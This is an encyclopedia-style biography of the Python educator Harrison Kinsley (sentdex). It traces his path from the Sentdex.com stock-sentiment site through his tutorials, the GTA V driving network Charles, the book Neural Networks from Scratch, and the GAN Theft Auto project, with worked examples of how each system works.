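# Harrison Kinsley (sentdex): from Python tutorials to teaching machine learning

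## From a stock-sentiment website to a Python channel, 2012 to 2016

Harrison Kinsley is an American programmer who teaches machine learning and the programming language Python on the YouTube channel sentdex and the website pythonprogramming.net. In machine learning, a model adjusts itself to fit examples instead of following rules that a programmer has written out. A neural network is one kind of model, built from layers of simple calculations whose numbers, called weights, are set during training. A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Kinsley has used all of these in his teaching, but he has no schooling in computer science. His first Python project was a website meant to measure whether people were writing positively or negatively about companies on the stock market.

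### Learning to program

Kinsley described these years in two interviews. In the earlier one, *Scraping and number crunching for a sentiment analysis website*, Kinsley was 23 and a customer of the interviewer, PythonAnywhere, a company that hosts Python programs. The interview probably dates from between the autumn of 2013 and early April 2014. It appeared on the company's blog a few posts before a notice about Heartbleed, a security flaw that became public in April 2014. It is also very likely one of two customer stories mentioned in the company's first newsletter of that year, which covered about six months of news (PythonAnywhere, 2014). Mouse Vs Python, a blog for Python programmers, published the later interview, *PyDev of the Week*, on 22 May 2017.

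In both accounts, he double-majored in philosophy and criminal justice and took no computing courses. He told PythonAnywhere that he would probably take economics instead of criminal justice if he could choose again. The accounts of how he came to programming differ in emphasis.

Kinsley told PythonAnywhere that he had started with a trading program. From about age 12 to 21 he made a living in virtual currencies, and he earned money on the side by buying and reselling web addresses. He did not name the currencies, but he must have traded something other than Bitcoin for the first several years, because Bitcoin appeared only in 2009, when he was in his late teens. He wrote the trading program himself in Pascal, an older language, as one giant loop full of "if" statements. He did not know about functions, the named blocks of code that a program can call whenever it needs them, which beginners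 usually learn about early.

He didn't mention the Pascal program in the 2017 interview. He said he had wanted to program since he was about 12 and had tried repeatedly, but hated it because it was tedious and confusing. By college he had a few online businesses and paid developers to do the coding. The two accounts are compatible, since a teenager can write a crude script that makes money and still dislike programming, and he also mentioned a hired developer to PythonAnywhere. But someone who read only the later interview would think he was a complete beginner when he came to Python, when he had already written the Pascal program.

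In both accounts, Kinsley wanted a program that would read the news about public companies and rate it, and he could not find anyone to write it for him. He tried Java and C but gave up on them, mostly, he said, because he felt no closer to what he wanted to build. Then a friend mentioned the Natural Language Toolkit (NLTK), a Python library for working with human language, and Kinsley went through its free textbook in a couple of days. He granted that language processing was neither the best nor the easiest place for a novice to start, but it was exactly what he wanted to learn.

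### How Sentdex.com worked

The website that came out of this, Sentdex.com, performed sentiment analysis, which uses a program to judge whether a text is positive or negative about something. The name joins "sentiment" and "index". Kinsley had in mind long-term investors, who might spot a sound company whose shares were temporarily cheap, and short-term traders, who might trade on the sentiment itself.

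Kinsley first collected text with a crawl bot, a program that visits web pages and copies their contents. It used standard Python modules to fetch the pages and search them for patterns, and he added a module that handles cookies for sites that tried to keep bots out. The sources for the stock data included the *Wall Street Journal*, Forbes and CNBC, according to Quantopian's *Long/Short trading strategy with WSJ, Forbes, and CNBC News sentiment*. Innocentius, in *Introduction to Sentdex and its NLP*, also named Twitter, Reddit, CNN and *USA Today*. Kinsley put the number of tweets at 5 to 15 million or more a day (roughly 60 to 170 a second). He ran the crawler, the stock prices and some of the calculation on PythonAnywhere's servers, on a plan that cost $99 a month, but he processed the tweets elsewhere because they took so much computing time.

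Next the program had to turn each text into a number. Innocentius, a doctoral candidate in management science, named NLTK as the tool for this, while Kinsley told PythonAnywhere that he had ended up writing his own language-processing module. Kinsley didn't give the formula in either interview. The simplest method is to count words. Sample code for the trading platform QuantConnect's *About Tiingo News Feed* adds one point each for "good", "great", "best" and "growth" and subtracts one each for "bad", "terrible", "worst" and "loss". To illustrate the principle, the table applies this list, which is not Sentdex.com's own method, to four invented headlines about one company.

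| Invented headline | Words that count | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best quarter in years as sales growth continues | best +1, growth +1 | +2 |
| Growth slows and the firm reports a loss | growth +1, loss −1 | 0 |
| Terrible week ends in another loss | terrible −1, loss −1 | −2 |
| Analysts see no growth this year | growth +1 | +1 |

The four scores add up to +1, so the company's average for the day is +0.25. The last headline is bad news but still gets a point because the count ignores the word "no". Errors like this are common in word counting. Some cancel out over thousands of articles, but errors caused by a phrasing habit that runs through all the coverage do not.

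Daily averages fluctuate, so Kinsley based the published signal on moving averages, each the mean of the most recent days' scores, updated daily. Suppose a company scores −1, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 on six successive days (again invented numbers). The mean of all six is about 0.7, and the mean of the last three is 2. When the short average rises above the long one, opinion is improving, and when it falls below, opinion is getting worse. Sentdex.com expressed the result on a scale from −3 to 6, where 6 was as good as −3 was bad, because Kinsley wanted finer steps on the positive side.

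In the last step, the site displayed sentiment for stocks, foreign exchange, bitcoin, politics and places. Sentiment for places appeared on a three-dimensional globe that turned in the browser. Google showcased such projects, and *The WebGL Globe* lists "Global Sentiment Analysis" by Harrison Kinsley among maps of earthquakes, volcanoes and airports. Kinsley told PythonAnywhere that a listing on Google's Chrome Experiments site had been a huge help with traffic.

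The site had little traffic. About six months after opening, it had 500 to 700 visits and 1,000 to 2,000 page views on a weekday, and around 300 visits a day at weekends, when the markets were closed. About 40 percent of visitors came for the stocks, about 30 percent for the political or general sentiment, and the other 30 percent for Kinsley's Python tutorials.

He also said he had felt like something of a pioneer at first, but then found that plenty of other people were working on the same idea. Innocentius, looking from outside, also thought the technology was not especially novel, but found the display of the data truly impressive.

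The best evidence on whether the scores were useful to investors comes from Quantopian, a website where amateurs wrote trading programs and tested them on past prices. Quantopian offered the Sentdex data, which covered nearly all the companies in the S&P 500 index, for $10 a month, with a free sample that began on 15 October 2012. To demonstrate the data, it posted a strategy that averaged each company's signal over three days. Every day the program bought the 25 shares with the highest averages and sold short the 25 with the lowest. (Short sellers sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less.) Quantopian reported that, on past prices, the strategy returned twice as much as the S&P 500 over 2014 and 2015.

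That test left out commissions and slippage, the difference between the price a trader expects and the price the trader gets. Both matter for a strategy that changes its holdings daily. One user called the results disappointing once they included the platform's default costs. Another said that a silly strategy of his own, with almost no real-world edge, showed a profit of 600 percent when he ignored costs. A third had heard that sentiment tends to follow prices, in which case a trader could get much the same information from the prices alone. Quantopian replied that it had meant only to give a simple example of the data in use, and conceded that it should have evaluated the signal separately from any trading strategy. So there is no good evidence here that anyone could have made money from the scores. Quantopian's listing does show that a self-taught programmer's side project had become a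 paid data product.

### The videos take over

vidIQ's *sentdex YouTube Channel Stats* (2025) lists 16 December 2012 as the day the account joined YouTube, two months after the sentiment data begins. Kinsley said the website opened about six months before the PythonAnywhere interview, which would mean it opened during 2013, after both the data and the account began.

Kinsley told Mouse Vs Python that he was only trying to market Sentdex.com when he started making videos. Some were about sentiment analysis and a few were about using Python for related tasks, and viewers liked the Python ones. For example, a playlist in the course directory Class Central has four videos on parsing Twitter, one on ranking users by influence, and three on streaming, saving and cleaning tweets. Running a site like Sentdex.com involved these tasks, so Kinsley could film them more or less as he did them.

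Encouraged by the response, Kinsley kept sharing things he had learned. Quite soon the channel had almost nothing to do with the website. By then, he said, he could not change the name, so people came to associate "sentdex", a word coined for a stock-sentiment website, with Python lessons. Early in this change, according to visitor figures from the first interview, nearly a third of the website's visitors were already coming for the tutorials.

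Those figures also suggest that in 2013 or 2014 the tutorials still shared an audience, and perhaps an address, with Sentdex.com. Kinsley later gave them their own site, pythonprogramming.net. Its founding date is uncertain, but by May 2017 it was well established, and Mouse Vs Python described it as a kind of text version of the videos. To run a program from a video, a viewer has to pause it and type out the code on the screen, and one wrong character can stop the program from working. On the website, the viewer can copy the code, read the explanation next to it and click through to the next part. The site also worked as a catalog. In his channel description, which vidIQ reproduces, Kinsley warns that about a thousand videos will not fit on the channel's front page and sends people to pythonprogramming.net to search.

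A three-part series on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, is typical of the format. The first part, *Intro and Skill Logic*, explains how to write a "skill", Amazon's word for an Alexa app, that reads out headlines from the world news section of the discussion site Reddit. It starts with a one-page website built in Flask, a web application library that a Python programmer may already know. In Flask, the programmer puts a short label above a function to tie it to a web page, and the function runs when someone visits the page. Kinsley explains that a voice app works in much the same way, except that the user speaks instead of clicking.

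He then builds the skill with Flask-Ask, an add-on to Flask. When the user starts the skill, one function has Alexa ask whether they would like the news. If the user says yes, a second function fetches the headlines, joins them into one string, has Alexa read them out and closes the skill. If the user says no, a third has Alexa give a slightly offended goodbye. The second part of the series covers the code that gets the headlines from Reddit, and the third covers testing. Kinsley also mentions that pythonprogramming.net runs on Flask. He told Mouse Vs Python that Flask had let him share his work in a way no other library had.

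Amazon promoted the series to its own developers. It wrote in a post that Python programmers might not recognize Kinsley's name but would probably know "Sentdex." Amazon counted over 125,000 subscribers to the channel and about 800 free tutorials on the website. The post's date is uncertain, so these figures can't be tied to a particular year, but the subscriber count was far larger than the few hundred daily visits Sentdex.com was getting when PythonAnywhere contacted Kinsley. The channel has since passed a million subscribers.

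### Teaching while still learning

Kinsley told Mouse Vs Python that he was pretty bad at both coding and teaching in the early days, but that the overwhelming majority of the responses were still very positive. His advice to anyone thinking of starting was "Don't worry be crappy!"

Kinsley recommended teaching even to people who didn't want to become teachers, and thought a blog would work as well as a video channel. Explaining a subject reinforces what the teacher knows and quickly exposes gaps. Publishing the explanation also brings corrections and tips from strangers, which he compared to peer review. He added that most employers seem to like candidates who can show a blog full of work.

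This advice worked for Kinsley, but people whose early tutorials were ignored or ridiculed do not get interviewed about it. A beginner who learns from another beginner may also pick up mistakes that nobody has corrected yet. Still, the advice is consistent with how Kinsley had learned, by starting on the program he wanted before he had the skills to write it.

He still considered himself a learner in 2017. He said he knew some JavaScript and C++ besides Python but was nothing special in either, and he got stuck whenever a task needed a C++ library that nobody had yet adapted for Python. He was away from home at the time, and a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers) had been training there for about five days to drive a car in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. He did not yet know whether it had learned to do so.

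## Teaching a neural network to drive in Grand Theft Auto V, 2017 to 2022

The driving project was about seven weeks old when that interview came out. Kinsley created its code repository, pygta5, on 5 April 2017, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. He called the driving program Charles, and his pythonprogramming.net series "Python Plays GTA V" explained how to build it.

The idea came from Universe, a platform from the AI company OpenAI that let programs play ordinary computer games. Articles had suggested that *GTA V* would be one of them, but OpenAI removed the game without explanation. Kinsley recalled in *Reading game frames in Python with OpenCV* that he gave up on the idea for a while, then wondered whether he needed OpenAI. A program could copy the picture from the screen and imitate key presses. The game also suited the project because add-ons made by players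 let him set the weather, the time of day and the amount of traffic.

Kinsley warned readers that he had not planned the series and would work through the problem as he went. In the first lesson he copied screen-capture code from a web forum, fixed two errors that kept it from running, and got two or three frames a second. He then disabled one part of the program after another until he found the slow step, an unnecessary image conversion. Without it he got 12 or 13 frames a second. A viewer known as Frannecklp later sent in a method that doubled the speed, as Kinsley reported in *Next steps for Deep Learning self driving car*.

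Kinsley's first driving program, in *Self Driving Car*, uses no neural network. It looks for straight lines on the road and treats the two most prominent as lane markings. When the car is in the middle of a lane, the markings appear to lean toward each other, so their slopes have opposite signs. If both slopes have the same sign, the car has drifted to one side and the program steers it back. Kinsley found that this worked much of the time, though the car sometimes went too fast, left its lane and got lost.

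### Recording and balancing the examples

For the next version, Kinsley drove and the program recorded him. A network trained this way gets pictures of the road paired with the keys a human pressed. Training adjusts its weights until its output matches the human's, so nobody has to write a rule about lane markings. Researchers were already using the method. *Ignition* (2018), a paper on driving a simulated Formula One car, builds on work that includes a 2016 steering network from the chipmaker Nvidia.

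*Training data for self driving car neural network* gives the recording program. The program copies the 800 by 600 pixel game window, converts the picture to grayscale and shrinks it to 80 by 60. This reduces each frame from 1.44 million numbers (480,000 pixels with three color values each) to 4,800. It then labels the frame "left" if the A key is down, "right" if D is down, and "forward" otherwise, even if the driver was braking or pressing nothing. Kinsley acknowledged that this ignored combinations such as slowing down while turning. He wanted to collect as much data as possible in as little time as possible, because he found driving politely in *Grand Theft Auto V* fairly boring.

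Most driving is straight ahead, which causes a problem in training. Suppose a recording has 8,000 forward frames, 1,000 left and 1,000 right. A network that always predicts "forward" is right 80 percent of the time but never turns. If the programmer discards 7,000 forward frames, always predicting "forward" is right only a third of the time, so the network has to learn what distinguishes a left turn from a right one in the picture. Kinsley's own recording, in *Balancing neural network training data*, was even more lopsided than this example.

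| Set of frames | Forward | Left | Right | Score for always answering "forward" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example, as recorded | 8,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
| Example, balanced | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 33% |
| Kinsley's, as recorded | 70,365 | 6,427 | 6,708 | 84% |
| Kinsley's, balanced | 6,427 | 6,427 | 6,427 | 33% |

Balancing removed 77 percent of his data. He pointed out that a programmer could instead keep all the data and change how the program uses the network's output, for instance by turning whenever the score for "forward" falls below 0.95.

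### Training the network and giving it the keys

Kinsley used AlexNet, a convolutional neural network from 2012 that became known for recognizing objects in photographs. A convolutional network applies small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in a picture. Each filter multiplies the pixels under it by its weights and adds up the results, so it produces a high number wherever a certain pattern appears, such as a slanting edge. Because the same filter covers the whole picture, the network doesn't have to learn separately what a lane marking looks like on the left and on the right.

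AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square. Four more convolutional layers each detect patterns in the previous layer's output, and two large fully connected layers combine the results. Kinsley's version outputs three scores, for left, forward and right, which add up to 1. He ran the training data through it eight times.

Kinsley held back 500 frames to test the network on pictures it had not trained on. But he had already shuffled the frames, and frames recorded a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical. Many test frames therefore closely matched frames in the training set, so a high test score would have been weak evidence that the network could handle new pictures. He had himself warned that a network could reach 99 percent in testing and still fail on the road.

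The code also has a mistake that skews the picture. The shrunken picture has 60 rows of 80 pixels, but the program splits its 4,800 numbers into 80 rows of 60 before passing them to the network, so pieces of neighboring rows end up side by side. The network could still learn because the training and driving programs both distort the picture in the same way. But the distortion probably made learning harder, since the network's filters rely on neighboring pixels staying together.

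In *Testing self-driving car neural network*, the program captures a frame, shrinks it, gets the network's three scores and rounds each to 0 or 1. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 become 0, 0 and 1, so the program presses the keys for a right turn. Scores of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 all round to 0, which matches none of the three actions, so any keys already pressed stay pressed. All three actions include the accelerator, and this version cannot brake.

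The network's first vehicle was a scooter, which Kinsley advised getting up to full speed by hand before the script took over. He thought the network did all right for one trained on only about 20,000 frames, and that it drove best on dark roads with well-painted lines.

Kinsley found the scooter too boring to record more data with, so in *A more interesting self-driving AI* he switched to a sportbike and turned the traffic back on. He used more than 300,000 samples after balancing, with frames of 160 by 120 pixels. If balancing kept the same share of frames as it had for the scooter, he would have needed to record about 1.3 million, but weaving through traffic involves more steering, so the real number was probably lower. The new program turned only when the score for a turn was above 0.75, and it tapped the steering key for 0.09 seconds instead of holding it down.

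Kinsley was pleased overall but reported many small problems, mainly with the controls. Each key is either pressed or not, and he wanted PID control, a standard engineering method that bases each correction on the size, duration and rate of change of the error. Viewers had been suggesting it for some time. He had told them he knew nothing about it and invited them to send code.

The recording tool had also come partly from a viewer, who answered Kinsley's request on Twitter for a way to log key presses while another window was active. Kinsley gave away the training data and the trained model. The original project page, *Using Python programming to Play Grand Theft Auto 5*, says the program reads the screen rather than the game's code, and so should work with other games too. By April 2024 the repository had 3,857 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) and 815 forks (copies other programmers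 make to work on).

### Charles on Twitch

In early May 2017 Kinsley began streaming Charles on the live-video site Twitch. TechSpot said the stream ran around the clock, but Motherboard gave its hours as 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. Motherboard also reported that squirrels had chewed through his internet connection. About 2,500 people were watching when PC Gamer published *Watch an AI try to drive through GTA 5 on Twitch*.

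By now Charles drove a car, an armored one that GTA BOOM, a fan site, described as invulnerable. Charles probably had more controls than the tutorial version, since TechSpot listed braking among its choices. A separate script checked the car's position and moved it to a random place if it had been stuck for long. Sometimes a stuck car rocked back and forth enough that the script didn't detect it, and Kinsley had to step in.

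The press mostly enjoyed the crashes. TechSpot compared Charles to a homicidal 13-year-old, and Autoblog described a police chase and shootout that ended with the car wedged between a wall and a garbage truck. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Watch this AI learn to drive inside Grand Theft Auto V* broke off because the car had gone into the sea. PC Gamer reported that Charles could weave between cars and mostly kept to the correct lane, but handled cross-traffic and corners badly and had an accident every two or three minutes. That accident rate was the closest the coverage came to a measurement. Nobody counted crashes per mile or compared Charles with the older program that followed lane markings.

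GTA BOOM reported that the streamed version could not learn, although several headlines promised an AI that was learning to drive. Kinsley had trained that version beforehand and was collecting data for the next one. Jones (2017), in *Watch a self-driving artificial intelligence try to drive around ‘GTA V’*, noticed that the driving didn't seem to get better however long one watched, and attributed this to the lack of short-term memory, as did TechSpot. Memory would have given the network more information about the moment it was in, but would not have made it improve during the stream. A network improves only when training changes its weights, and these were fixed. Some long-term viewers told themselves that Charles was getting better, but any apparent improvement may have been luck.

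### What a single frame leaves out

The missing memory did affect the driving itself. Charles chose which keys to press from one frame at a time, and a single frame does not show motion. If a car 20 meters ahead is pulling away, Charles can carry on, but if the gap is closing at 20 meters a second, they will collide in one second. The frame can look identical in both cases. A second frame taken a tenth of a second later would distinguish them, because the other car would be 2 meters closer in the dangerous case.

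A network with fixed weights also produces the same output every time it receives the same picture. If the car is against a wall and the output is "forward", the next frame shows the same wall and the output is "forward" again. TechSpot saw Charles smash into unbreakable walls repeatedly. Kinsley planned to add some memory, saying that even a few frames would let the program detect whether the car was moving forward or backward, and how fast.

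Memory would not have fixed everything. A recording of a competent human driver mostly shows the car where it should be. After a small mistake, the network receives an image slightly different from any in the recording, so its next output is more likely to be wrong. The errors build up until the car is somewhere the recording never showed, such as a ditch. PC Gamer's description fits this pattern, since most of the wrecks came after Charles had dodged traffic and shot off the road. Researchers had a remedy called DAgger, which *Ignition* also covers. The network drives, a human marks what it should have done in the situations it reached, and those corrections go into the next round of training.

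Later in the tutorials, Kinsley added a ready-made object detector, which recognized cars, people and traffic lights in the game even though it had been trained on real photographs. In further videos he moved to color, higher resolution, joystick input and following a route. Between the first Charles and the second, he used the game for GAN Theft Auto, a project with the programmer Daniel Kukieła. Vice covered the project in *A neural network made this version of Grand Theft Auto 5*.

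The project added models with memory in 2022, when it restarted with a new system. The system's developers call themselves "we" and give no names, so it is unclear who built which part, but the streams ran on Kinsley's Twitch channel. People no longer had to record their own driving, because computer-controlled drivers in separate copies of the game produced the examples, which a server sent to the training program. The network output continuous values instead of choosing among keys, and it had an extra input for where it should go. From 1 May 2022, the stream showed the model learning, which the earlier stream had not done.

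In April the team used Xception, a newer convolutional network than AlexNet, and on 7 May it moved to a larger one, InceptionResNetV2. On 13 May it began training a version that took several stacked frames, and on 23 May one with recurrent layers, which carry information from one frame to the next. A recurrent model went on the stream on 28 May but ran for only a day. The team returned to InceptionResNetV2 without recurrent layers and trained it until 5 July, then stopped the stream because the model was no longer improving.

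This doesn't show that memory was useless, because the recurrent model had gone through only 19,250 batches of data on the stream, while the model that replaced it already had 184,250 and finished with 752,000. The team also published no driving scores to compare them. Others carried on with the idea. *Self Driving Car in Video Games*, a program last updated in January 2024, drives in the same game by passing a sequence of frames through a convolutional network and then a transformer, the type of network behind large language models.

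### More deep learning

Kinsley had meanwhile asked his YouTube audience what to do next. In a channel post, a copy of which is stored with sentdex's *Unboxing the Unitree G1 Edu Humanoid*, he was shocked by the number of replies and concluded, "More deep learning/AI stuff it is." The question was open-ended, and people who already followed a channel about neural networks were likely to ask for more on the subject. The post probably dates from late 2017 or the first days of 2018, because he mentions training a chatbot and playing around with Halite, an AI programming competition.

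Kinsley wanted the chatbot to talk to people on the Twitch stream "and not sound like a total idiot". In *Creating a Chatbot with Deep Learning, Python, and TensorFlow Part 1*, he starts with 1.7 billion Reddit comments, chosen because he wanted something less polished than film dialogue. The program pairs each comment with one reply, and the network learns to produce the reply from the comment, much as a translation program produces a French sentence from an English one. Like Charles, the network imitates what people did. Kinsley thought all the real work was in collecting and arranging the data, and that building and training the model was the easy part.

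For Halite, Kinsley used no human examples. Players in Halite II command fleets of spaceships that compete for planets, and in *Deep Learning* he sets two copies of a bot, again named Charles, against each other. Each ship randomly chooses to attack, mine a planet its side already holds, or go to an empty one. The program describes each ship's situation in 60 numbers, such as the distances to the nearest enemies, and saves them with the ship's choice. Kinsley then trains a network only on the winner's choices. Winners make many bad moves too, but over many games good moves should appear more often on the winning side. The trained network can then replace the random choices, and the process can start again. These lessons were uploaded between 9 and 12 January 2018, according to the dates listed with sentdex's *Introduction*.

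The site also has a series on building AI for the strategy game StarCraft II and another on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The reinforcement learning series teaches Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The program adjusts its estimate for an action toward the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If a move earns 1 point, the best next move has an estimated value of 10 and the discount is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Deep Q-learning uses a neural network to make the estimates, because a game can have too many situations to list in a table.

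Kinsley also returned to driving with Carla, a simulator for research on self-driving cars. There the program learns from rewards instead of copying a human, so it can learn from what happens after a mistake, which the recordings used to train the first Charles rarely showed.

Most of these lessons rely on libraries such as TensorFlow to handle the mathematics of training, so a viewer could build Charles without knowing how a network adjusts its weights. The site's "Practical Machine Learning" series covers more theory, explaining how the main methods work, from fitting a straight line to data up to deep learning.

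## A textbook and a generated game with Daniel Kukieła, 2020 to 2021

In January 2020 Kinsley began raising money for a book that would teach neural networks without such libraries. He wrote *Neural Networks from Scratch in Python* with Daniel Kukieła, who had been working with him for about two years.

Kukieła had worked on the chatbot that learned from Reddit comments. In *Training a Model*, a later lesson in the chatbot series, Kinsley describes the code as a project he has been working on with "my friend, Daniel". It is the first of the popular projects on Kukieła's GitHub account, daniel-kukiela. The code adds tools to TensorFlow's translation software, so a reader can supply comments and replies, run one script to prepare them and another to train the network.

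The two also worked together on the Carla driving simulator, and *Longer-term model results* describes how that went. The car could turn left, turn right or go straight. It earned 1 point for every frame above 50 km/h, lost 1 for every slower frame, and lost 200 for a collision, which ended the attempt. At about 15 frames a second, one crash canceled out 13 seconds of fast driving. The network's estimates of future reward grew out of control, so Kinsley and Kukieła cut the crash penalty to 1 point.

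That mostly fixed the runaway estimates, but the car now always chose the same action. Giving the network the car's speed as an input helped a little. Then they replaced Xception, which has about 23 million adjustable numbers, with a simple network of about 3 million, because Kinsley suspected the larger one was memorizing its examples. The small network improved over 125 hours of training, but adding more cities and a brake did not help.

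The smaller penalty may have caused a new problem. A car stuck below 50 km/h lost about 15 points a second, while crashing lost it only 1 point and stopped the losses, so a slow car could score better by crashing. Kinsley doesn't discuss this, but he says the best version used a reward weighted by time.

### The case against ready-made libraries

Kinsley gave his reasons for the book on its sales page, *Neural Networks from Scratch in Python Book*. He wrote that teachers of deep learning have to simplify, and usually do so by importing a library and choosing a solved problem with a simple dataset and a network known to work on it. This is enough for a basic task such as telling cats from dogs, but a learner who then tries something new "will probably fall flat on [their] face" and ends up changing settings blindly, hoping that one works.

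His own tutorials had often worked this way. The Carla project had involved a lot of trial and error, and Kinsley admitted that he and Kukieła should probably have thought about the size of the network earlier.

Still, this was an argument for buying a book, and Kinsley gave no evidence that people who build a network by hand do better later than people who start with a library. Understanding the calculations would help someone see why a penalty of 200 points disrupts a network's training, but they still wouldn't know what the penalty should be. Starting with a library also has an advantage, which Kinsley had benefited from himself, because a beginner who gets a car moving on the first weekend has a reason to continue.

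The book assumes basic Python and high-school mathematics. Kinsley reassured readers that he had not done well in math at school, had taken no math courses in college, and had learned what he needed free online. The book starts with single neurons and builds up to layers, activation functions, loss, and backpropagation with various optimizers. Each step appears first in plain Python, where the reader writes out the arithmetic, and then in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, which does the same arithmetic faster and in fewer lines.

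### One neuron

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and adds one more number called the bias. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 0.2, 0.8 and −0.5, and the bias is 2, the output is:

(1 × 0.2) + (2 × 0.8) + (3 × −0.5) + 2 = 0.2 + 1.6 − 1.5 + 2 = 2.3

A programmer can type this in plain Python almost unchanged. NumPy has a single function that multiplies the two lists and adds up the products. A layer is a group of neurons that receive the same inputs but have their own weights and biases.

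An activation function comes between layers. Without one, extra layers would add nothing, because doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six, which one neuron can do alone. A common activation function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others as they are. The output of 2.3 would stay 2.3, but with a bias of −1 the sum would be −0.7 and the neuron would output 0.

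Training begins with the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. If the neuron should have produced 2, its output is too high by 0.3, so its weights have to come down, and the weight on the input of 3 should change most because it has the most influence on the output. One simple rule is to multiply the error by the input and by a small step size, here 0.05, and subtract the product from the weight. The bias follows the same rule with an input of 1.

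| Number | Input | Old value | Change | New value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First weight | 1 | 0.2 | −0.015 | 0.185 |
| Second weight | 2 | 0.8 | −0.030 | 0.770 |
| Third weight | 3 | −0.5 | −0.045 | −0.545 |
| Bias | 1 | 2 | −0.015 | 1.985 |

With the new values the neuron outputs 2.075, so one step has removed three quarters of the error. A step size of 0.2 would have overshot to 1.4, which is further from 2 than the original output. The optimizer is the part of the program that decides how far to move each weight. When Kinsley trained the chatbot, he had adjusted the step size by hand, starting at 0.001 and lowering it in stages to 0.0001.

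In a larger network, a weight in an early layer affects the loss only through the layers after it. Backpropagation calculates that effect by starting at the loss and working backward, multiplying the effects of each layer on the next. If one neuron feeds another through a weight of 4, raising the first neuron's output by 0.01 raises the second one's sum by 0.04. The program does such calculations for every weight, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats this over many examples.

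### Paying for the book

Kinsley raised the money on Kickstarter, where people pay for projects in advance. He asked for $5,000. According to BackerKit's *Neural Networks from Scratch in Python*, 1,123 people pledged $54,975 between 10 January and 9 February 2020. The book probably came out between the end of that campaign and 21 June 2021, when GAMINGbible's *This is what an AI thinks GTA V looks like* introduced Kinsley as the book's author.

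A printer makes each softcover or hardcover copy to order, in full color, and delivery usually takes three to six weeks. Some pages have codes that open an animation on the reader's phone. Every version includes a PDF and access to a shared Google document, where readers can highlight a passage and ask a question about it. The authors or other readers can answer, and the authors can see which passages confuse people and improve them. The accompanying videos and code are free, and a companion project covers the same material in more than 40 other programming languages.

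It isn't clear who wrote which parts. The sales page uses the phrase "we (the authors)" but is mostly in Kinsley's voice. GAMINGbible credited Kukieła for the game but mentioned only Kinsley in connection with the book. *Daniel Kukieła*, a listing by the bookseller Bookbot, does include the book under Kukieła's name.

### How GameGAN draws a game

The GAMINGbible article was about the pair's next project, GAN Theft Auto, which imitates a stretch of highway in *Grand Theft Auto V*. Kinsley released a video of himself driving in it in mid-June 2021. GAN Theft Auto produces the next picture in response to a key press, with no copy of the game running, whereas Charles had chosen which key to press in response to a picture from the game.

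The "GAN" stands for generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces pictures. The discriminator receives real and generated pictures and scores how real each one looks. Training adjusts the discriminator to better distinguish real pictures from generated ones, and the generator to produce pictures that score higher.

Kinsley and Kukieła started from GameGAN, a system that Nvidia had developed with university researchers. *Learning to Simulate Dynamic Environments with GameGAN* (Kim, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains why the system uses a discriminator. Earlier networks learned to predict video by matching the real next frame as closely as possible, which often produced blurry pictures. If a ghost in Pac-Man is equally likely to turn left or right, a network can keep its average error low by drawing a faint ghost on both sides, but a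 discriminator can easily learn that real frames never look like that.

GameGAN produces each frame in two main steps. First, a recurrent network called the dynamics engine updates a list of numbers that summarizes the state of the game, using the latest frame, the key the player pressed, and some random numbers, which allow for events the player doesn't control. Then a second network, the rendering engine, turns the summary into a picture. That picture becomes the latest frame, and the process repeats. An optional memory stores what the network has drawn in each place on a grid, so that a maze looks the same when the player returns.

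The system has three discriminators. One takes single frames, another takes short sequences, and the third takes two successive frames and a key press. Some of the third discriminator's training examples pair real frames with the wrong key, such as a car moving left with the label "right", and it should classify these as mismatches. Without this check, the generator could produce convincing video that didn't respond to the player's key presses.

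Nvidia trained GameGAN on 50,000 episodes of Pac-Man. The generated ghosts chased the player and ran away after Pac-Man ate a capsule, although nobody had programmed that rule. *Playing With GANs* points out that the copy needs orders of magnitude more computation than the arcade original.

### Twelve drivers on one highway

Kinsley and Kukieła first tried the method on Vroom, a simple racing game they had made. They then moved to a far more detailed game but kept the task small, with one car on one stretch of road and three actions: left, straight and right.

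According to Sentdex's documentation for *GANTheftAuto*, they collected their examples with a modification for *GTA V* and a Python script that steered cars along paths calculated from the game's road data. The driver, which they named DumbAI, followed fixed rules, and they ran 12 of them at once. The script varied the paths to cover as many car positions and actions as possible. Unlike the recordings for Charles, these examples also had to show the car off course, because a person playing GAN Theft Auto might steer anywhere.

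The program recorded 10 frames a second, each 80 by 48 pixels in color, or 11,520 numbers. Kinsley and Kukieła also enlarged GameGAN's networks, adapted them to non-square images, and wrote a program for playing the generated game, which Nvidia's release lacked.

Nvidia lent them the computer, a DGX Station A100. It had four A100 graphics processors and a 64-core main processor, according to Engadget's *Tool around in a real-time generated AI version of 'GTAV'*. The loan presumably suited Nvidia too, since a popular teacher was showing what its research and hardware could do. In 2021, Bhutani interviewed Kinsley on *Chai Time Data Science* about the book, the channel and his business. They also discussed how the machine had helped him over the previous few months, and Bhutani thanked Nvidia for helping to arrange the conversation.

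The picture was only 80 by 48 pixels, so a separate network sharpened it. The published version enlarges the picture eight times. If that figure applies to each side, the result is 640 by 384 pixels, or 64 pixels for each one the network receives, and much of the finer detail on the screen is estimated by the network.

The project took two months. Kinsley told Eurogamer, in an interview that Top40 Charts reposted, that neither of them had known much about GANs and that the work was "a lot of trial and error and just small tweaks". They trained 15 versions of GameGAN and 30 of the sharpening network before choosing the final ones. He said the first attempt had worked much better than they expected.

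### Shadows, mountains and a divided police car

In the video, a shadow moves with the car, the sun's reflection shifts across the rear window, and the mountains get closer as the player drives toward them. These effects surprised Kinsley, who had written no rules for them. In early versions the car could pass through the roadside barriers, but in later ones the barriers stopped it.

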